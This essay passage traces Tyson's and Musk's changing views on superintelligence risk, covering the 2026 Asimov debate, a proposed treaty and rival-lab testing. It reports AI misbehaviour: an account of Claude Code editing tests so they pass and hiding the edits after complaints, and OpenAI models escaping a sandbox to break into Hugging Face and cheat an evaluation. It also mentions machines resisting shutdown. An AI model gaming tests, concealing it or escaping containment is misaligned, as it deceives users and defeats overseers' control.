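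Company leaders may have a motive to exaggerate, because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. In 2018, though, they had seemed to have a motive to reassure. Tyson had deliberately seated the three panelists from industry between the two academics, and Tegmark remarked that at every such debate the academics say "this might happen" while the companies say "everything will be fine". If commercial interest was a reason to discount what companies said, then executives who had begun to warn against their own products deserved more attention. Tyson had also told Delio that the developers of a new technology are not the ones who panic about it, so the alarm of 2023 was unusual by his own account.

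At Rev 4, Tyson accepted that AI needed some guidance, with checks and balances, and that it deserved the same "healthy respect" as any powerful tool. Neither Fox nor InformationWeek reports which rules he had in mind.

InformationWeek objected instead to Tyson's assumption that the public would end up rejecting misinformation. The same objection applies to what he had told Fox about the internet. People who learn that videos can be fake may go on trusting the ones they like and dismiss a true recording of a politician as a forgery. In 2018, Tyson had proposed that schools teach children not to be duped online, just as children already learn to avoid con artists. That might help against fakes, but it would not protect people from a machine that has escaped human control.

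### Adam Becker and the AI god

Tyson returned to the predictions of technology billionaires in 2025, in StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*. Becker is a science writer with a doctorate in cosmology who attacks Silicon Valley's plans for humanity in his book *More Everything Forever*. The episode's discussion of Musk was mostly about his ambition to colonize Mars. On AI, the episode mainly criticized Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for saying that AGI would solve problems such as global warming.

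Becker was far more dismissive than Tyson had ever been. He said intelligence is "not one number" that a computer can keep turning up. He also argued that exponential trends always end. Computer chips had doubled in power at regular intervals only because manufacturers spent more and more on each doubling, and a silicon transistor cannot be smaller than an atom. This argument about trends is the episode's best challenge to Musk's 2015 claim to Tyson that self-improvement would be "non-logarithmic". But a trend can end far above human level, and a machine could be better than people at designing AI even if intelligence isn't a single number.

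The person who pushed back was probably Tyson. The transcript has no speaker labels, but this speaker said he was older than Becker and remembered computers that needed a room-sized cooling system. He said that chips had become much more efficient, so it was "not obvious" that energy would halt the growth. Someone also asked why it was crazy to think that an AI smarter than Becker could solve a problem he couldn't. Becker answered that people already knew how to deal with global warming and that the obstacle was human behavior.

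Becker then said that billionaires imagined an "AI god" that would be a genie for them and an overlord for everyone else. Someone in the studio objected that if you can control it, it is not a god. Becker agreed, called the whole idea "incoherent", and said the good news was that no such thing was coming. Tyson did not adopt this view in his closing speech. If the idea is incoherent because a god wouldn't take orders, that doesn't rule out a powerful machine that doesn't take them, which is what Musk feared.

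Tyson's own conclusion was about wisdom, as it had been at the end of the Musk episode ten years before. He said that the future would depend on "how wise we are in the face of our own creations", and he asked inventors to think about how to harness what they make, as people harness a horse, which is still a horse but does what they need it to do. But people can harness horses because they understand horses better than horses understand them, whereas a superintelligence would understand people better than people understood it.

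## Does Tyson's 2026 remark about a treaty bring him to Musk's view?

In March 2026, Tyson told a New York audience that nobody should build a superintelligence and that nations should agree on this by treaty. This was the closest he had come to Musk's view of the danger. But Musk had not asked for such a ban. By 2026 he was building some of the most capable AI models, and he wanted governments to intervene only as a last resort.

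Tyson was chairing the museum's annual Asimov debate, as he had in 2018. The American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026) gives the date as March 17 and lists six panelists. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eric Schmidt used to run Google. The others were the statistician Cynthia Rush, the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch, Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental costs, and Latanya Sweeney, who works on technology in the public interest. Nobody mentioned Musk, so Tyson was answering Soares, who shares Musk's fear.

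### Indifference or containment

Soares said that people worried too much about giving weapons to machines. He argued that humans became dangerous without anybody giving them guns (American Museum of Natural History, *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, 2026, transcript). He said that if you put 10,000 naked people in the savanna, their descendants work their way up to nuclear weapons, and that AI companies are trying to automate that ability.

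Tyson asked how "evil AI" gets into a program. Soares answered that the danger was indifference, not malice. Developers grow their models by training them, so the models pick up tendencies that nobody chose. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. When a user asks for a program that passes certain tests, Claude Code sometimes edits the tests to make them easier. If the user complains, it agrees that this was wrong, tries again, and may edit the tests again but hide it better. Soares concluded that it had enough information about what the user wanted. Training had rewarded it for passing tests, and it had learned to pass them by editing them. If a machine that could invent its own technology had goals as wrong as that, he said, it would transform the world and "we die as a side effect".

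The transcript attributes the Claude Code story to Schmidt, but it must be Soares's, because Schmidt goes on to offer a solution to "your problem of it deceiving you". The transcript also attributes to Callison-Burch a reply that sounds like Soares. Rush had said that a language model is only mathematics underneath, and the reply was that a house cat is only biochemistry and can't kill you, but that doesn't mean tigers are fake.

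Soares's argument resembles Musk's example of the happiness machine but is more pessimistic. Musk imagined builders who chose a bad goal, while Soares said builders cannot reliably give a machine the goal they choose. Indifference also requires no emotions, whereas Tyson thought in 2015 that a robot would need them to be dangerous.

Schmidt objected that Soares was making "an enormous number of assumptions", including discoveries that nobody had made. He said that today's systems predict the next word and that people set their objectives. He also said that Claude will do all the steps if a user tells it to, to which Soares replied, "Sometimes." Schmidt expected AI to control other AI and thought people could contain a superintelligence. He still wanted red lines, and was most interested in the one at recursive self-improvement, when he thought humanity would have to decide what to allow.

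Schmidt was right that an edited test is a long way from the end of humanity. But he said there was plenty of evidence for containment and gave none. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that they did it to cheat on an internal evaluation. Neither model was a superintelligence, which would presumably be harder to contain.

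### Tyson's closing words

Tyson had joked about extinction all evening and admitted that as host he ought to be more neutral. Then he asked each panelist to describe the year 2030. Soares hoped that leaders would by then see superintelligence as "lethally dangerous" and be "putting a treaty in place". He said they could keep self-driving cars, drug discovery and even autonomous weapons, and that stopping only the race to build smarter machines would be "easier than nuclear arms control".

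Tyson, who spoke last, began with his old point that people get used to each advance in AI, and he expected much more of it in daily life by 2030. He made an exception for AI that "transcends all of our intelligence", saying, "I have to agree with Nate." Because the prospect of mutual destruction had brought the Cold War powers to negotiate, he had "some confidence" that people would "come to the table" as the dangers of AI became "more and more real". They would want to keep the AI that finds new medicines, but would say of AI that surpasses human intelligence, "that branch of AI is lethal" and "No one should build it." Tyson said everyone "needs to agree to that by treaty".

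Much of this came from Soares, who had just used the word "lethally", proposed a treaty, exempted other AI and mentioned arms control. Tyson's main addition was a reason to expect nations to sign.

Tyson's most quoted words are part of a forecast of what people would say once they came to the table, and the museum's transcript puts them in quotation marks. The sentence about a treaty comes after the quotation ends, so the transcript presents it as his own statement. A transcriber placed the quotation marks, so they are not conclusive, but Tyson had also just said that he agreed with Soares. He most likely meant both that he supported a ban and that he expected governments to adopt one when the danger was plain. He did not say what the laboratories should do until then.

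The headlines reported Tyson's demand but left out his forecast. TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* said that Tyson "wants to ban AI superintelligence", and India Today's *Neil deGrasse Tyson warns super-intelligent AI is a threat to humanity* (2026) added "we must stop it". Both describe what he wanted fairly, but they make him sound more alarmed than he was. He ended the evening by citing Ray Bradbury, who said he wrote about apocalyptic futures so that people would know to avoid them.

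The quotation also changed a little as it spread. TechRadar has "Nobody should build it" where the transcript has "No one", but the meaning is the same. TechRadar also quotes Tyson as calling treaties "the best we have as humans", while the transcript has "the best we have is humans". TechRadar's wording makes better sense here, because Tyson has admitted that treaties are not perfect.

### Is superintelligence like a nuclear war?

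Under mutual assured destruction, each of two enemies can destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither can gain by attacking if both know this. The comparison fits superintelligence well if Soares is right that it would kill everybody, whoever built it. Winning the race would then be worthless, and a government would give up nothing of value by signing a treaty.

But governments would have to believe that. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone, and expects a rival to build it anyway. Holding back would do little to reduce the risk, and would leave the rival with all the power if the machine could be controlled. The government therefore has a reason to build it, and so does its rival. A treaty could let both hold back, but only if each could check that the other was complying.

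Everyone also knew what nuclear weapons did, because the United States had dropped two on Japan. Tyson assumed that the dangers of superintelligence would become just as real to people in time. Accidents like the one at Hugging Face may make them so. But Soares had warned that fixing problems after release works only while the machines are "a lot dumber than the humans", so the most convincing evidence might come too late to use. People may also get used to the warnings, if they get used to AI as easily as Tyson thought.

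The Cold War treaties were also less ambitious than the one Tyson wanted. The superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads before they agreed to cut them, and they still have thousands. A ban on superintelligence would have to work before anyone built one.

Crawford told the audience that the big technology companies were spending $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which she compared to 20 Manhattan Projects a year. Construction on that scale is hard to hide, so inspectors would at least have something to look for, but the companies would also have a great deal of money to lose from a ban. TechRadar objected that software, unlike a bomb, crosses borders easily. That would make it harder to enforce a ban on a finished system, but it would be less of an obstacle to stopping the huge training projects that would come first.

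Neither Tyson nor Soares said how capable an AI would have to be before the ban applied. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, is easy to exempt because it is narrow AI. General models are more difficult because they do useful research, but the laboratories are also trying to develop them into superintelligence.

Tyson's treaty would also need the consent of the countries whose interest in AI had led him to dismiss the pause letter, and for much longer than the six months the letter asked for. He could reply that a treaty, unlike a letter, binds governments, and that they would sign out of fear for their own survival. But he did not explain why he had changed his mind about what was realistic.

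### How he may have got there

Two guests on *StarTalk* had given Tyson reasons to worry before the debate. One, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal would tend to resist being switched off. StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro* introduces him and Friedman as the 2024 winners of the Future of Life Award, given by the institute behind the pause letter. The other, Geoffrey Hinton, won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. The Singju Post lists AI's ability to deceive and its potential to surpass human reasoning among the subjects of Hinton's interview, which Tyson recommended to the audience at the debate.

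Other prominent people had moved in the same direction. In October 2025, several Nobel laureates and celebrities warned specifically about superintelligence. Tegmark, who had debated with Tyson in 2018, explained their case in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025).

None of this proves that Tyson changed his mind. He did not say at the debate that any of these people had persuaded him, and in 2025 he had also given an hour to Becker, who thought that no AI god was coming. Tyson did tell the audience that he had joined a class action against Anthropic for training its models on pirated books, including about nine of his own, but that dispute is about copyright and has little bearing on whether superintelligence would be lethal.

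### What Tyson has said since March

Two months after the debate, Tyson interviewed the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Pangambam (2026), in *StarTalk*, transcribed the episode under the title "There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)". Tyson keeps inviting guests who disagree with one another, so a guest's opinion is poor evidence of his own. In August he played a game on a Fox comedy show, where the panel speculated about whether technology could surpass human intelligence. Addvensky (2026), in *Neil deGrasse Tyson*, used the headline "Get AI To Solve Its Own Problem". If that was Tyson's advice, it was close to Schmidt's plan for AI to control AI, about which Tyson had asked in March, "What could go wrong?"

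He was more serious on September 17, when a reporter stopped him in New York and asked about whistleblowers who thought AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a "risk of taking us all over" but stressed the technology's many good uses. He wanted guardrails on the "edge" of AI and called on the heads of AI companies and world leaders to prevent a "mutual assured destruction scenario". In March, he had said that the prospect of mutual destruction would bring people to negotiate, but now he was using the phrase for the disaster itself.

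In November he was still asking for international rules. Fox News Radio's *"We're All Going to Die"!?* (2026) summarizes him as saying that "global guardrails are essential". Guardrails sound milder than a ban but could include one, so it is unclear whether Tyson had softened his view or was using a looser word for the same thing. On both occasions he was speaking about AI in general, not replying to Musk.

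### Musk's position in 2026

Musk remained worried, but he had become resigned to the race. In July he gave an interview to *The Economist*. *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a summary on an internet forum, reports that he predicted AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and doubted that humans would still be in control in ten. It adds that he had earlier put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent and now thought AI's momentum "inexorable". The News International quoted him in its headline, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). He had recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

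Musk had also founded an AI company, xAI, now part of SpaceX, in 2023, the year he signed the pause letter. In October 2026 his biographer, Walter Isaacson, asked him about this on the podcast *The Builders*. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, Musk said that the existential risk remained but that no individual could stop a worldwide race. He could either watch or take part, and taking part might let him steer the technology. He had taken much the same approach with OpenAI in 2015. Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026) criticized the reason Musk gave in August for building powerful AI before others did.

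Musk told Isaacson that he would steer AI by making it seek the truth and be curious about the universe. As a warning, he cited HAL 9000, which had orders to deliver the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and could satisfy both by delivering them dead. The example is a good argument against giving a machine contradictory orders, but it doesn't answer Soares's objection that developers don't know how to reliably give a machine a chosen value, such as curiosity. A curious machine might also find people interesting without caring what happened to them.

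Musk's views on regulation had changed more. In 2017 he had wanted to start with a government agency. He later told *The Economist* that leading AI companies should talk about safety every few weeks and give their rivals a week or two to examine each new model before its release. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he said. He wanted the government to act only if a company failed to deal with a problem that a rival had reported, because officials without "a deep technical understanding" would struggle to judge a model.

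Musk defended the plan on September 15 at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. 李 published the session in Chinese as *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. Musk compared a developer to a writer who can no longer see the mistakes in his own manuscript. He said developers may also tune a model to pass their own tests without making it safer, while rivals would bring different tests. Companies could keep logs to catch any rival that used its access to copy the model, he said. He noted that film studios had rated their own films to avoid government censorship, and said AI companies could start just as quickly, without waiting for a meeting of the United Nations. He accepted that Congress might later set up a regulator.

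A rival would probably be good at finding faults, but it would have a motive to exaggerate them to delay a competitor, or to overlook them in the hope of lenient treatment in return. Somebody would have to decide which reported faults were real and stop the release if necessary. Musk left that to the government, so he still needed officials with the technical knowledge he said they lacked.

International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) reported that by September, other company heads were asking for more than Musk was. Musk wrote that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was right, then explained that he was endorsing Amodei's judgment of the risk, not his whole plan for a slowdown and regulation, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). He also mocked companies that warned of a 10 percent chance of extinction while asking investors how many shares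 they wanted, though his own estimate had been at least as high and he was building the technology too. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026) reported that he repeated the proposal for rival testing in October.

Musk did not discuss Tyson's treaty in any of these interviews, but he thinks the race cannot be stopped, so he presumably does not expect a ban to work.

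### A treaty or a test by rivals

Tyson's treaty would stop a company from building a superintelligence, whereas Musk's review would begin when the company had built one and was preparing to release it. The review may come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a superintelligence could escape the same way before any rival had seen it. Musk's review is better suited to the models that companies are releasing now, which Tyson's treaty would not cover.

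A government could therefore adopt both, requiring tests by rivals for ordinary models and forbidding anything beyond an agreed limit. The regulator Musk used to want falls between the two, because it could have ordered a pause and later lifted it, whereas Tyson gave no condition for lifting his ban.

Tyson and Musk had nearly swapped positions since the pause letter. Tyson now expected the world to agree on a ban, while Musk thought nobody could stop the race. The early evidence favored Musk on that point. In September, he called for American and Chinese laboratories to cooperate, a week before President Trump was due to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Experts thought the two leaders were unlikely to reach a sweeping agreement on AI, according to *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026). Companies could begin testing one another's models without such an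 agreement, but Tyson's ban would require one.
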